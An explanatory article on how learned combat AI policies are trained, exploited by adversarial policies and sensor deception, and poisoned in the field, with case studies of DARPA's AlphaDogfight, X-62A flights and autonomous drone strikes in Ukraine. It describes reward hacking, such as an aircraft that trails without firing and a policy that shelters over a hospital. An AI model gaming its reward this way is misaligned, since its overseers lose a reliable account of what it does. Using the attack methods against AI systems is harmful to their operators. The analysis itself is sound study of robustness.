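# Deception and unforeseen strategies in military AI decision systems

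## How a combat policy is learned and how it can fail

Military AI decision systems are programs that choose combat actions or recommend them to a commander, using rules learned from data or from practice in simulation. Armed forces use or test them to fly aircraft and drones, recognise targets in images, defend computer networks and draw up target lists. Unlike the rules that programmers wrote for older military software, the learned rules are usually a very large set of numbers that nobody can read as instructions. An opponent can look for situations that the training left out and steer the system into them. Training can also produce a way of winning that the designers never expected and may not want.

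### A simulated duel

In a simulator, a program might fly one of two aircraft, each armed with a gun. Ten times a second, it receives a short list of numbers: its own speed and height, the distance to the other aircraft, and the angle between its nose and the target. It responds with an action, such as a hard left turn or a burst of fire. The program's *policy* is the rule that turns what it observes into an action.

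Developers used to write such policies by hand. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (Gorton, Strand and Brathen, 2024) describes how they interviewed experts, turned the answers into a conceptual model, and coded the model as a decision tree or similar script. The work is slow, each step loses some of the experts' knowledge, and trainee pilots fight simulated enemies that behave predictably. The learned alternative is usually a neural network, a long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. It can represent far more varied behaviour than a script, but its weights contain nothing like the line of code that explains why a scripted aircraft turned sharply left.

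*Reinforcement learning* sets the weights by trial and error. After every action the simulator moves on to its next state and returns a number, the *reward*. Suppose the reward is +1 for shooting the opponent down, −1 for being shot down and 0 at every other moment. Training then searches for the policy with the highest expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, the discount factor, is a number at or just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

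One widely used method, Q-learning, shows how little the procedure needs to know about flying. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of all the reward still to come if the aircraft takes action a in situation s, and after each step it corrects that estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s′ is the situation that followed, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and α sets the size of the correction. Suppose the estimate for a hard left turn is 0.20, the turn itself earns no reward, and the best action in the new situation has an estimate of 0.60. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the estimate for the turn rises to about 0.24. Over many such corrections, credit for the kill spreads backwards from the final shot to the turns that set it up, without any instruction in tactics.

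A beginner almost never wins, though, so it learns almost nothing from a reward that arrives only at the end of the fight. Designers address this with *reward shaping*, which means giving small extra rewards for signs of progress. In the duel they might give 0.01 for every step on which the aircraft's nose points at the opponent. A three-minute fight has 1,800 steps, so with γ set to 1, an aircraft that sits behind its opponent and never fires can collect up to 18, while a quick kill ends the fight and earns little more than 1. The designers wanted the aircraft to get into firing position and then fire, but they rewarded it mostly for getting into position.

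### Practice against oneself, and what it leaves open

The learner also needs an opponent. Human pilots are scarce and scripted enemies are too predictable, so developers often use *self-play*, in which the policy trains against current or earlier copies of itself. The opponent improves at the same pace as the learner, so the fights stay close enough to be instructive. Go programs that defeat human champions learned this way.

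How good is the result? Combat training of this kind usually treats the duel as a two-player zero-sum game, one in which whatever one side gains the other loses. Such a game has a *value*, v: the average payoff that a perfect player can guarantee against anybody. Write u(π, σ) for the average payoff of policy π against opponent σ. The *exploitability* of π is then

v − min u(π, σ)

with the minimum taken over every possible opponent. In words, it is the game's value minus what the policy earns against the opponent best suited to beat it. A perfect policy has exploitability zero.

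In rock-paper-scissors, suppose a win scores 1, a loss scores −1 and a tie scores 0, so the value of the game is 0. A player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Against an opponent who always plays paper, this player loses with rock in 50% of rounds, ties with paper in 25% and wins with scissors in 25%. The player's average score is 0.25 − 0.50 = −0.25. No strategy does better against this player than always playing paper, so the player's exploitability is 0.25 a round.

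| Policy (rock, paper, scissors) | Payoff against constant rock | Against constant paper | Against constant scissors | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one third each | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50%, 25%, 25% | 0 | −0.25 | +0.25 | 0.25 |
| 100%, 0%, 0% | 0 | −1 | +1 | 1 |

In the crudest form of self-play, each new policy learns to beat the one before it. If training on this game starts with constant rock, the next policy plays constant paper, the one after that plays constant scissors, and the fourth plays constant rock again. Each policy beats its predecessor in every round, so a chart of wins against the previous version would show unbroken success. Yet exploitability stays at 1, the worst possible value, however long training runs.

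Training a policy against all its earlier copies helps. If each new policy is the best response to the average of everything played so far, the long-run average of play approaches perfect play in any finite two-player zero-sum game. These conditions are hard to meet, because a neural network trained on air combat finds a decent response among the manoeuvres it happened to try, not the best one, and developers tend to deploy the latest policy instead of the average of all of them. *SUB-PLAY* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2024) states that self-play cannot guarantee an equilibrium (here, perfect play on both sides) within a finite amount of training, and that a policy away from equilibrium is always exploitable. But an exploitable policy might lose one round in a million or every round. An armed force needs to know how large the weakness is, which theory alone cannot establish.

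A policy can win nearly all its trial matches and still be highly exploitable. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a policy that always plays rock wins 99% of its matches against a pool of 100 opponents if 99 always play scissors and one always plays paper, yet it is as exploitable as a policy can be. Each opponent in a trial gives only a lower bound on exploitability, because the opponent best suited to beat the policy would do at least as much damage. Trials can therefore prove that a policy is bad, but they can't prove that it is good unless the testers have tried that best-suited opponent. A serious enemy has every reason to look for a strategy that beats the policy after the trials are over.

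That search is easier once the policy has stopped changing. While both sides learn, each must adapt to an opponent that keeps changing. If one side freezes its policy, its responses become a fixed part of the other side's environment, and the other side has an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem. Ma and colleagues prove a version of this for two opposing teams: with the victims' joint policy fixed, the attacker can treat the whole victim team as part of the environment. The attacker doesn't need access to the victims' weights, only the chance to play against them repeatedly. An opponent trained this way against one particular policy is an *adversarial policy*. It may be useless against anyone else, as with the adversarial policies that beat top Go programs but lose to ordinary amateurs.

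Freezing a policy is normal practice for machines that move in the physical world, because a drone that keeps experimenting after delivery could crash. Ma and colleagues point out that a manufacturer may leave months or years between updates, and that one successful adversarial policy then threatens every customer who bought the same product. Their own attack also allows for an attacker who sees only part of the field, as a real enemy would. It trains a separate sub-policy for each number of victims the attacker might have in view and switches between them during play. It outperformed the earlier method in two simple simulated games, including a predator-prey chase. Retraining the victims against the attack failed to stop it, and mixing several policies or fine-tuning them reduced the damage only moderately. These games are much simpler than combat, and the attack assumes unlimited practice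 against the victim, which is less plausible for a weapon its owner keeps secure than for one the enemy regularly captures.

### Deceived from outside, misdirected from within

*Deception* is a deliberate act by an opponent that makes a system, or the person using it, believe something false and act on it. A program "believes" something false when its estimate of the situation is wrong, such as when it gives a high score to "tank" while the camera is pointing at painted plywood. An adversarial policy may or may not use deception. For example, an opponent who plays paper against a rock-heavy policy wins without deception, because the policy observes the game correctly but follows a poor rule.

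An opponent can deceive the system by manipulating what its sensors observe, using decoys, camouflage, false radio signals or *adversarial examples*, which are inputs deliberately altered so that a trained model misreads them. Even an excellent policy will then choose an action that suits the false observations rather than the real situation.

An enemy can also corrupt a policy through its training data, and how easily depends largely on when the system learns. Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, an opinion piece by the researcher Ayeza Areej, distinguishes static systems, which learn once from a fixed body of data, from continual learners, which keep updating in the field. An enemy has to reach a static system's data before delivery, but can influence a continual learner through its own actions on the battlefield, which supply much of the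 data. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors learner starts with the perfect one-third mixture and adjusts to what it sees. The opponent plays scissors for a few weeks and accepts some losses. The learner drifts towards playing rock 50% of the time, and its recent results are its best yet. Then the opponent switches to paper and gains an average of 0.25 a round. The learner will eventually adjust back, but that may be too late if an enemy has saved the switch for a decisive engagement.

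Areej's worry about certification follows from this. Testers can measure a static system and give the commander a list of its known weaknesses, but a certificate for a continual learner describes a policy that may no longer exist a month later. Freezing the system, however, gives an adversarial policy the fixed target it needs. Ma and colleagues suggest periodic updates as a defence, though these would bring back the certification problem.

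A combat policy can fail without an enemy causing it. An *unforeseen strategy* is a way of winning that the designers did not anticipate, whether or not they would approve of it. Some of these strategies are what the designers hoped for. Gorton and colleagues list developing new tactics as one use of learning agents because the agents explore with few restrictions.

Others are worthless. The aircraft that trails its opponent for three minutes without firing is an example of *specification gaming*, which means earning high reward by meeting the letter of the objective while defeating its purpose. The training procedure correctly maximised the reward it was given, but that reward did not measure what the designers wanted.

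A strategy can also be effective but illegal. Suppose the designers of the duel make it more realistic by programming the simulated opponent to hold its fire near a hospital. A learner that strays over the hospital survives longer, so training reinforces the habit until the policy fights every engagement there. The policy wins, but it does so by using a protected site as a shield, which the law of armed conflict forbids. The simulator doesn't account for the law unless someone programs it to, and a penalty for flying over hospitals won't cover the ambulances or schools that the designers forgot. Gorton and colleagues describe training with a separate reward for each objective, which lets designers specify more of what they care about but doesn't help with things they failed to think of.

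*Distribution shift*, a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it encounters in use, makes both kinds of failure worse. Training corrects a policy only in the situations that come up. If no copy in self-play ever flew below 500 metres, the policy's behaviour at 200 metres has been neither corrected nor checked. Weather can force an aircraft down to that altitude, or an enemy can deliberately draw it there by flying low. Simulators also differ from the battlefield, so a strategy that worked well in training may depend on a quirk of the simulated physics.

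### Where learned systems stood in late 2026

Full reinforcement-learning policies were still mostly confined to simulators and test ranges. Dogfighting agents had moved from computer contests to flight tests, and researchers were studying trained opponents for pilot training. In weapons in daily use, the learned part was more often a recogniser, a network that developers train on labelled pictures to find a vehicle in a camera image and then join to conventional guidance. Such a network isn't trained with a reward for winning a fight, but it is fully exposed to distribution shift and to deception through the sensor.

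Ukraine had the most of these. Usually a pilot picks a target and software steers the drone over the last stretch, so the attack can continue if the radio link is jammed. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* cites figures from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute that drew on dozens of interviews. According to those figures, hit rates rose from 10–20% to 70–80% with this guidance, and one or two drones did the work of eight or nine. Many of the interviewees build or fly these drones, so the exact figures deserve some caution. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* reports that Ukraine's defence ministry claimed in September 2026 that successful AI-guided strikes had risen tenfold since the start of the year. The ministry added that a human makes the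 decision to use the technology. Software that helps staff officers find and rank targets had also spread. Areej credits it with some of the speed of the American campaign against Iran in early 2026, when US Central Command claimed to have struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

Attacks with no human link at all are a different matter, and two reports from the summer of 2026 need careful handling.

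The first was reported on 10 June but took place in 2024, in a single test. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, told New Scientist that ten quadcopters had flown to the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar with no connection to an operator and attacked whatever their software found. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) relays his account that piloted drones went to look afterwards and that the toll was "a couple of soldiers, one truck". HuffPost Greece's *Εξολοθρευτές στο μέτωπο* adds that Kokhanovskyy supplied the technology but did not oversee the test. No recording of the attack exists, and observers inferred the deaths from what lay on the ground. The claim therefore rests on a second-hand account from one man with a commercial interest, about a place where many other weapons were killing people. It may well be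 true, but nobody has confirmed it.

The July case is much better documented. On 6 July a Russian drone exploded in the city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians, and on 24 August The New York Times reported that the drone had chosen its own target. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), the evidence comes from Ukrainian officers, drone specialists and forensic investigators. The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. The wreckage had cameras but no antenna for communicating with an operator. It also contained an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that costs a few hundred dollars. The computer held terrain images for navigation and code that, according to the specialists, showed which kinds of object the drone was meant to recognise and attack. They think the operators sent the drone towards a petrol station and the software picked the final target,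 probably propane tanks.

The deaths are established, but the evidence about the hardware is incomplete. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, Nvidia confirmed the module from photographs. But the reporters photographed modules in two other drones, and the article doesn't show the wreckage of the drone that killed the civilians. That drone's missing antenna and radio silence are strong evidence that nobody was piloting it. They can't show that software chose the target, because a drone flying to fixed coordinates wouldn't need an antenna either. Only the code could settle that, and the public account of the code comes from one side in the war. The drone also missed its target and hit a nearby apartment building, so an ordinary guidance failure determined who died, whatever the software had selected.

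Ukraine's government forbids AI from making the final decision to strike, but accounts of its forces' practice differ. An officer told New Scientist, according to Channel 24's *Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів*, that his unit uses no drones that select and hit targets on their own. Yet Meduza cites a former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, as saying that Ukrainian forces are testing such systems in Crimea. Analysts cited in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026) describe Hornet drones that are launched towards a rough area and then find and track targets, but do not make clear whether a person approves each strike. In November, AFP reported, according to LB.ua's *В ООН обговорить заборону автономної зброї зі штучним інтелектом* (2026), that autonomous weapons had not yet come into mass use, though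 analysts had recorded Russia using them in Ukraine and the United States using them against Iran.

Some of the Russian drones used in Zaporizhzhia failed to explode, and their module was not encrypted. If the Ukrainian specialists read the code correctly, the defenders now know which shapes the software is trained to recognise, and so what to hide or fake to deceive it. Any other drone with the same recogniser will make the same mistakes until someone in Russia retrains the recogniser.

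## The AlphaDogfight Trials and the flight tests that followed

In September 2019 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon, asked eight teams to each build a program, or *agent*, that could fly a simulated F-16 and shoot down another at close range. The teams ranged from Lockheed Martin, a large arms manufacturer, to small companies such as Heron Systems. The contest, called the AlphaDogfight Trials, was preparation for a larger programme, Air Combat Evolution (ACE), which aimed to put automated dogfighting on real aircraft and persuade pilots to trust it.

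DeMay, White and colleagues (2022), who worked at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, recount in *AlphaDogfight Trials* that the laboratory built the simulator and ran four events. In November 2019 and January 2020 the agents fought programs that the laboratory had written, and in May 2020 they fought each other. A three-day final followed in August, online because of the pandemic, and its winner then faced a human pilot. The agents improved quickly. In November they struggled simply to fly the aircraft, according to *DARPA*, Aviation Week's report on the final. Colonel Daniel Javorsek, who managed ACE, said that by January pilots thought the agents' flying looked a lot like basic fighter manoeuvres.

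### A gun without bullets

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021), by the team that finished second, describes the rules of the simulated fight in detail. The simulator gave each agent the position, speed and attitude of both aircraft and the damage each had taken, and it accepted new commands 50 times a second. It added no sensor noise. An opponent therefore couldn't hide, jam a radar or pass off a decoy as an aircraft, so the agent could be wrong only about what the opponent would do next.

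The weapon was just as idealised. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was inside a narrow cone in front of its nose. Aviation Week describes the cone as 3,000 feet long and one degree wide, while Pope and colleagues put the limit at one degree on either side of the nose and add that the weapon did nothing at less than 500 feet. The damage per second depended only on the distance d, in feet:

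damage per second = (3000 − d) / 2500, for d between 500 and 3,000

An opponent at 500 feet took damage at a rate of 1 per second, one at 1,750 feet took half that, and one at 3,000 feet took none. Benjamin Bell, Heron's lead developer, told Aviation Week that because of the cone, the agents did not have to learn when to pull a trigger, a skill for which there is very little data. An aircraft lost when its health reached zero or when it sank below 1,000 feet, a limit pilots call the *hard deck*. A fight with no loser after 300 seconds was a draw.

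### Heron's league

The laboratory trained its own best agent through self-play. DeMay and colleagues describe a library of frozen earlier versions, from which the program picked opponents for the newest version, favoring strong ones. Once the newest version won often enough, it joined the library and training moved on to the next. This helps prevent the endless cycling that the simplest form of self-play produces in rock-paper-scissors.

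Heron went further and trained its agent, Falco, against a *league*, a population of agents built to differ from one another. Bell told Aviation Week that the league had 102 agents, with different rewards, ways of controlling the aircraft and network designs. A policy trained only against earlier versions of itself encounters a narrower range of tactics, while a varied league is more likely to exploit its weaknesses during training. Bell credited the league with making Falco robust enough to beat every opponent it met, but that doesn't establish robustness against other kinds of opponent. All 102 league members learned in the same simulator with the same magic gun, so none could expose Falco to an enemy that falsifies its sensor data.

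Aviation Week reports that Falco practiced for billions of dogfights over about five weeks, but also gives the figure as at least 4 billion "training examples", and equates Falco's experience with 30 years of flying an F-16. The "examples" were probably moments within fights. Thirty years is about 950 million seconds, so 4 billion whole fights would have lasted a quarter of a second each. Falco issued about ten commands a second, so 4 billion single decisions would take nearly 13 years in the air, which is the same order of magnitude as the article's 30 years and still far more practice than any pilot gets.

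Ten commands a second was slow for the contest. Bell thought many rivals were issuing 50. Heron attributed Falco's steady aim to a control strategy that emphasised smoothness.

On the last day the top four teams played a knockout, with 20 fights in each match. Heron beat Aurora 17 to 2 and Lockheed Martin beat PhysicsAI 13 to 2. Heron then won the final 16 to 4. That afternoon Heron's agent, Falco, met a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course, known only by his call sign, Banger, who had more than 2,000 hours in the aircraft. Falco won all five fights. According to the Center for Public Integrity, an American investigative newsroom, Banger never fired a shot, and Falco had killed 213 computer opponents and died 16 times during the event.

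### The head-on attack

Falco won most of its fights by turning straight at the opponent, firing as the two aircraft closed nose to nose, and swerving at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. The Air Force has a training rule against this tactic, so the Center for Public Integrity overstated its novelty in calling the plan "unimaginable for human pilots". But fighter pilots don't typically take such shots, according to Eric Squires, an engineer at the Georgia Tech Research Institute, which finished sixth in the contest. In an account published by GTRI (2020), he recalled that the pilots the institute interviewed about how to win had stressed getting behind the opponent and staying there, whereas Heron won by facing its opponents.

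The attack suited this simulator because it let the aircraft with the better aim win before any of the turning and energy management that pilots spend years learning came into play. If each aircraft flies at 600 feet a second, about 410 miles an hour, they close head-on at 1,200 feet a second and cross the whole damage zone, from 3,000 feet down to 500, in about two seconds. The damage formula depends on distance alone, and both aircraft are at the same distance from each other, so they do equal damage if both keep their noses on target throughout. If one loses its aim for a fifth of the pass, it does about a fifth less. Bell explained the victories over Lockheed Martin similarly, saying that both aircraft were pointing at each other and doing damage, and that Falco gained during the fractions of a second when its opponent's aim slipped.

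Falco's precise aim depended on perfect data on its opponent's position. At 500 feet, one degree spans less than nine feet, so the nose has to point almost exactly at the opponent's centre. At 1,000 feet, an error of 20 feet in the estimated position would have been enough to put the opponent outside the cone. The cone also did damage instantly and had unlimited ammunition, whereas real shells take time to arrive, so a pilot has to aim at where the target will be.

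The simulator also removed most of the reasons to avoid close, head-on shots. American training rules keep aircraft at least 500 feet apart and forbid shots from too far forward, at angles above 135 degrees. The simulator enforced neither limit, and Javorsek told Aviation Week that both aircraft, Banger's included, routinely broke them. The distance rule prevents collisions in training, but it also has a combat purpose. According to the Center for Public Integrity, a pilot who destroys an enemy at very short range may fly through the wreckage and suck metal into the engine. At the closing speed above, an aircraft that destroys its target at 500 feet reaches the wreckage 0.4 seconds later. But the simulator ended the fight as soon as one side's health hit zero, and Pope and colleagues don't list collision among the ways to lose, so Falco could not have learned to avoid debris in training.

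Banger was also handicapped by flying with a virtual-reality headset and replica controls. He did not feel the forces of hard turns, but if anything, this helped him.

Banger took the head-on attack seriously, even though all this suggests it may be an *artefact*, a tactic that works only because of how the simulator was built. He told Aviation Week that the training rules had given him habits, that he might not be comfortable putting his aircraft where it could hit something, and that the AI exploited this. The training rules wouldn't apply in a real war, but the habits would remain. He also wanted the tactic on his own side. If he had an autonomous aircraft with him against a single enemy, he said, "I would love to have it take that high-aspect gunshot", meaning the shot from the front.

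He has a point about the willingness to take the shot. An air force may well accept a risk of collision for an uncrewed aircraft that it would refuse for a pilot, and an enemy whose agents fly this way would confront human pilots in the situation where they are most reluctant to shoot. But the 5–0 score depended on Falco knowing exactly where its opponent was and out-aiming it in a two-second exchange in which both sides can be hit. Without that knowledge, the odds move towards even, with the agent's owner losing an aircraft about as often as he destroys one. That could still be a good trade for a cheap drone against an expensive fighter, but it would be a poor one for an F-16.

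### Banger's fifth fight

In the earlier trials, Bell said, Falco's predecessors at Heron flew into the hard deck almost half the time when they were on the defensive. A human opponent could exploit this by chasing an agent downwards and waiting for it to crash, without having to hit it. Heron set out to eliminate the habit before the final.

Banger had watched the earlier matches and was allowed to learn during the event, while the agents were not. He changed tactics in his fifth and last fight. DeMay and colleagues describe aggressive manoeuvres that took him out of the plane of the fight and let him survive the first passes. He also took the fight down towards the minimum altitude, which Bell read as an attempt to make Falco crash. "Thankfully we didn't hard-deck," Bell said. Falco stayed above the limit and won.

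The repair held in its only public test against a human. That match lasted about ten minutes, whereas an adversarial policy can practise against a frozen agent for as many fights as the simulator will run. Heron's agents had been failing in one of the most obvious places for an enemy to look, and the team learned of the weakness only through the earlier trials. Five fights against one pilot, even a very good one, are little evidence about what other weaknesses remained.

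### What the rewards taught

The simulator's reward was too rare for an untrained agent to learn from. DeMay and colleagues describe an alternative to reward shaping called *curriculum learning*, in which designers leave the reward unchanged, start the agent on easier versions of the task, and increase the difficulty as it improves. The laboratory's staff warn that shaping tends to encourage behaviour that is unintended or "not in the spirit of the game", and that it can keep an agent from finding the best policy because the developer has already built in part of the solution. They combined a curriculum with self-play for their own agents, and they argue that a well-designed curriculum can make shaping unnecessary.

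Lockheed Martin's team disagreed and called shaping necessary. Their paper gives every formula, so readers can see how leaving out a term produces a tactic. The agent was hierarchical. It had three separately trained policies, each able to fight a whole duel, and a fourth network, the policy selector, which chose among them ten times a second.

The first of the three, called Control Zone, was the traditional fighter pilot. Its reward depended on aim and also on position, so that it earned most by pointing at the opponent from directly behind. The other two, Aggressive Shooter and Conservative Shooter, had no such term. Their aim reward depended only on how far the nose was from the target. The published formulas give these values at each step:

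| Situation | Control Zone: position reward | Shooters: aim reward |
|---|---|---|
| Behind the opponent, nose on it | +1 | 0 |
| Behind the opponent, nose 90° off | +0.5 | −0.73 |
| Head-on, nose on the opponent | −1 | 0 |
| In front of the opponent, nose 90° off | −1 | −0.73 |

Control Zone lost two points for going from a perfect tail chase to a head-on pass, while the shooters lost none for this change in angle. All three policies also earned rewards for getting the opponent into the gun's cone and lost some for being in the opponent's, but only Control Zone was penalized for coming too close, and only when it approached from behind. Pope and colleagues report that the shooters learned to attack from all sides, "including head on", because the angle to the opponent's tail played no part in their reward.

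The head-on shooting was probably partly a side effect and partly a design choice. The team wanted aggressive shooters and named its agents accordingly. Former pilots and an Air Force officer watched recordings of the fights and helped adjust the rewards over several rounds, so nobody can have been surprised by the result. More importantly, two agents built separately with different training methods both ended up shooting from the front. Lockheed Martin's agent also beat a graduate of the weapons instructor course 5–0, taking shots head-on and from the side and exploiting the pilots' mistakes. The most likely common cause is the simulator and its scoring.

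The selector's reward supports that reading. Pope and colleagues built it mainly from terms resembling the contest's damage formula, so that the strategies would match the contest's scoring. This was sensible engineering, and it worked. But even a perfectly chosen reward would have trained the agents to do what earned points in the contest, which gave no points for returning safely.

Their results also provide a rough test of reward shaping. One version of the selector, Agent 10, earned reward only for the gun. The next version used the same three underlying policies but added small penalties for poor aim and for flying too low. Each version fought 300 evaluation duels. Agent 10 finished with 91 more wins than losses, while the shaped version finished with 119 after three days of training and 126 after four. The penalties may not account for the whole difference, because the starting positions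 in training also changed, and the three underlying policies were already shaped. Still, the gain is large enough to explain why a team with a deadline would accept the risks that the Johns Hopkins staff describe.

When the team moved an agent from one type of graphics processor to another, the same network with the same inputs gave outputs that differed by about one part in a million. The team suspected differences in how the chips round numbers. These small differences occurred fifty times every simulated second and carried the aircraft steadily off its proper course, sometimes far enough to turn a win into a loss. The team fixed this by training every policy with inputs truncated to six decimal places and outputs truncated to two. Since rounding can change the result of a fight, many of the differences between a simulated F-16 and a real one can too.

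### From the simulator to the air

ACE skipped its planned flights on small-scale aircraft and went straight to the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that the Air Force Test Pilot School in California has heavily modified to imitate other aircraft. In December 2022, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), agents from four organisations flew it over several days. The opponents and the weapons were simulated, and a safety pilot on board could take over.

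The programme's manager, Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, reported no major issues but "some differences compared to simulation-based results". DARPA's announcement doesn't specify these differences, though they may be the most useful result of the flights. Hefron's description would fit either a small delay in the controls or a tactic that stopped working altogether.

*USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) describes dogfights in 2023 in which an agent flew the X-62A against a real opponent, an F-16 with a pilot in it. Over 21 test flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. The dogfights began with defensive manoeuvres and progressed to nose-to-nose attacks, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. The safety pilots never had to switch the agent off during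 the dogfights.

The flight tests showed that a learned policy can fly a fighter through hard manoeuvres near another aircraft without endangering the crews. They provided much less evidence about Falco's tactic, because an aircraft that breaks off at 2,000 feet never enters the part of the zone where the simulated gun did most of its damage. At a constant closing speed, the contest's formula gives such a pass only 16% of the damage available to one that continues to 500 feet. The safety margin that made the test acceptable therefore removed most of the reason for attacking head-on. Kohler's article gives no score for the fights, so the outcome can't be compared with the 5–0 result of 2020.

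The agent also still had its privileged view of the enemy. In *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning*, the Air Force test pilot Gregory Search (2025) explains that the X-62A's agent received everything it needed to know about the opponent as data sent by the opponent, not from the X-62A's own sensors. This data amounted to fewer than 100 numbers, whereas a working fighter's sensors can produce megabits every second, which must be turned into an estimate of where the enemy is. Search writes that the X-62A lacked real-world sensors, contested environments, missions other than air-to-air combat, and "non-cooperative adversaries". The other F-16 was cooperative in the sense that it sent the agent its position, however hard its pilot was flying.

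Search also describes what an agent would face without that help. Radar warning receivers report threats that aren't there. Radars can be ambiguous about a target's range and speed. Infrared cameras lose aircraft that don't stand out against the sky, and an aircraft that loses GPS must rely on inertial navigation, whose error can grow by 0.8 nautical miles an hour or more. These problems occur even when the enemy isn't trying to cause them, and an enemy who knows about them can cause them on purpose.

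### Live sensors, and the opponent still missing

In April 2026, in a programme called HAVE HEAT, the Test Pilot School tested an AI agent that relied on a real sensor. The official account is Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. The Air Force revealed the flights only on 4 August, according to D'Urso's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026). The X-62A carried a Legion Pod, a Lockheed Martin sensor that finds aircraft by their heat. The pod tracked a live T-38, a small training jet, and passed the track to the agent, which flew the X-62A into position to intercept. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports that the agent completed 27 intercepts in eight flights.

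New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* explains that test aircraft of this kind typically work from simulated sensor data, sometimes with a target that exists only as a computer file, so that engineers can isolate one problem at a time. In HAVE HEAT, the agent coped with live, noisy data. This was the first time in the public record of the X-62A that the agent used live sensors to track its opponent.

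However, an intercept is simpler than a dogfight, and there was only one aircraft to find. Lockheed Martin describes a live target and a tactical position, but it doesn't mention flares, jamming or a second aircraft posing as the first, or say how many attempts failed, if any did. Its announcement calls the result proof that its AI can "effectively and reliably" link sensor to action aboard a combat aircraft. The 27 intercepts support this for a T-38 that isn't trying to fool the pod. Infrared sensors are among the easier sensors to mislead, and combat aircraft have carried flares for decades to do this.

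Meanwhile, the Air Force had begun modifying ordinary F-16s for the same work under a programme called VENOM. DARPA (2026) announced on 16 July that an agent had flown one of them at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. A pilot stays in the cockpit and can use a switch to move between human and AI control. The conversion does not change the jet's core software, so the Air Force no longer depends on one unique aircraft for its tests. According to Smith (2026), in *AI Agent Flies Modified F-16 in DARPA, Air Force VENOM Test*, the modified jets had made their first airworthiness flights only in June. DARPA's announcement presents the July flights as a test of an agent's control of the aircraft and does not describe an opponent.

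None of these public accounts describes an opponent who tried to deceive the agent. Air forces don't publish all their tests, especially those that reveal how to fool an aircraft they hope to buy, so such a trial may have taken place without an announcement. But the successes that DARPA and Lockheed Martin have made public don't show how well an agent would withstand deception. In the contest and the early X-62A flights, deception through the sensors was impossible because the agent didn't rely on sensors to find its opponent. HAVE HEAT made such deception possible, but the published description doesn't indicate that anyone attempted it.

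The omission will be harder to sustain in the next stage. Mock dogfights within visual range have become routine for these agents, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*, and DARPA is turning to combat beyond visual range, where pilots and agents can see the enemy only through instruments. It is doing this through a programme called Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR). Wertz (2026), in *AIR*, describes a plan to develop tactics for several aircraft at once, first on crewed F-16s and then on an uncrewed combat aircraft. The programme's manager, Lieutenant Colonel Patrick Highland, confirmed the move from single aircraft to groups in Shephard's *AI-controlled F-16s advance towards autonomous multi-aircraft operations in US*.

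Search reports that AIR plans to study agents that see only part of the situation, under uncertainty and in conditions that drift from those they trained on. These conditions are closer to real combat than anything in AlphaDogfight, but an agent that learns to handle random error can still be fooled by errors an enemy introduces deliberately. Brigadier General James Valpiani, who ran the programme until July 2026, said in DARPA's announcement that "many hard questions remain" about the performance and trustworthiness of combat AI in the fog and friction of war.

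## Superhuman Go programs beaten by weak opponents

Banger had only five fights to find a weakness in Falco. Researchers have measured what opponents can achieve without that limit on practice, first against simulated robots and then against programs that play the board game Go far better than any human.

### The blocker that never stood up

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues attacked another group's published policies, which had been trained by self-play to control robots in a physics simulator. In a game called You Shall Not Pass, two humanoid robots start face to face. The runner wins if it reaches a finish line; otherwise the blocker wins. Each robot's policy receives the position, speed and contact forces of its own joints, plus the positions of its opponent's joints.

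The published policies had practised for between 680 million and 1,360 million time steps. Gleave and colleagues froze the runner and trained a new blocker against it for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many. The new blocker's only reward came at the end of each game. With the runner frozen, its replies become part of the new blocker's environment. If T(s, a, b) gives the chances of each next situation when the blocker does a and the runner does b in situation s, the blocker now faces

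T′(s, a) = T(s, a, b), with b drawn from the runner's fixed policy π(s)

Training one adversary took about eight hours on four processor cores.

The ordinary blocker won 47% of its games against the runner, while the adversary won 86% without ever standing up. It dropped to the floor in a contorted position and moved its limbs seemingly at random, and the runner fell over without being touched.

The adversary had found particular postures that disrupted the runner's network. Unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the adversary's success, because a limp robot and a robot that moves at random are also unlike the opponents the runner had practised against, and each won less than 1% of its games.

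To see how the postures worked, the team repeated the games with a *masked* runner, whose input for its opponent's position stayed fixed whatever the opponent did.

| Runner | Games lost to the ordinary blocker | Games lost to the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Receives the opponent's position | 47% | 86% |
| Masked | 78% | 1% |

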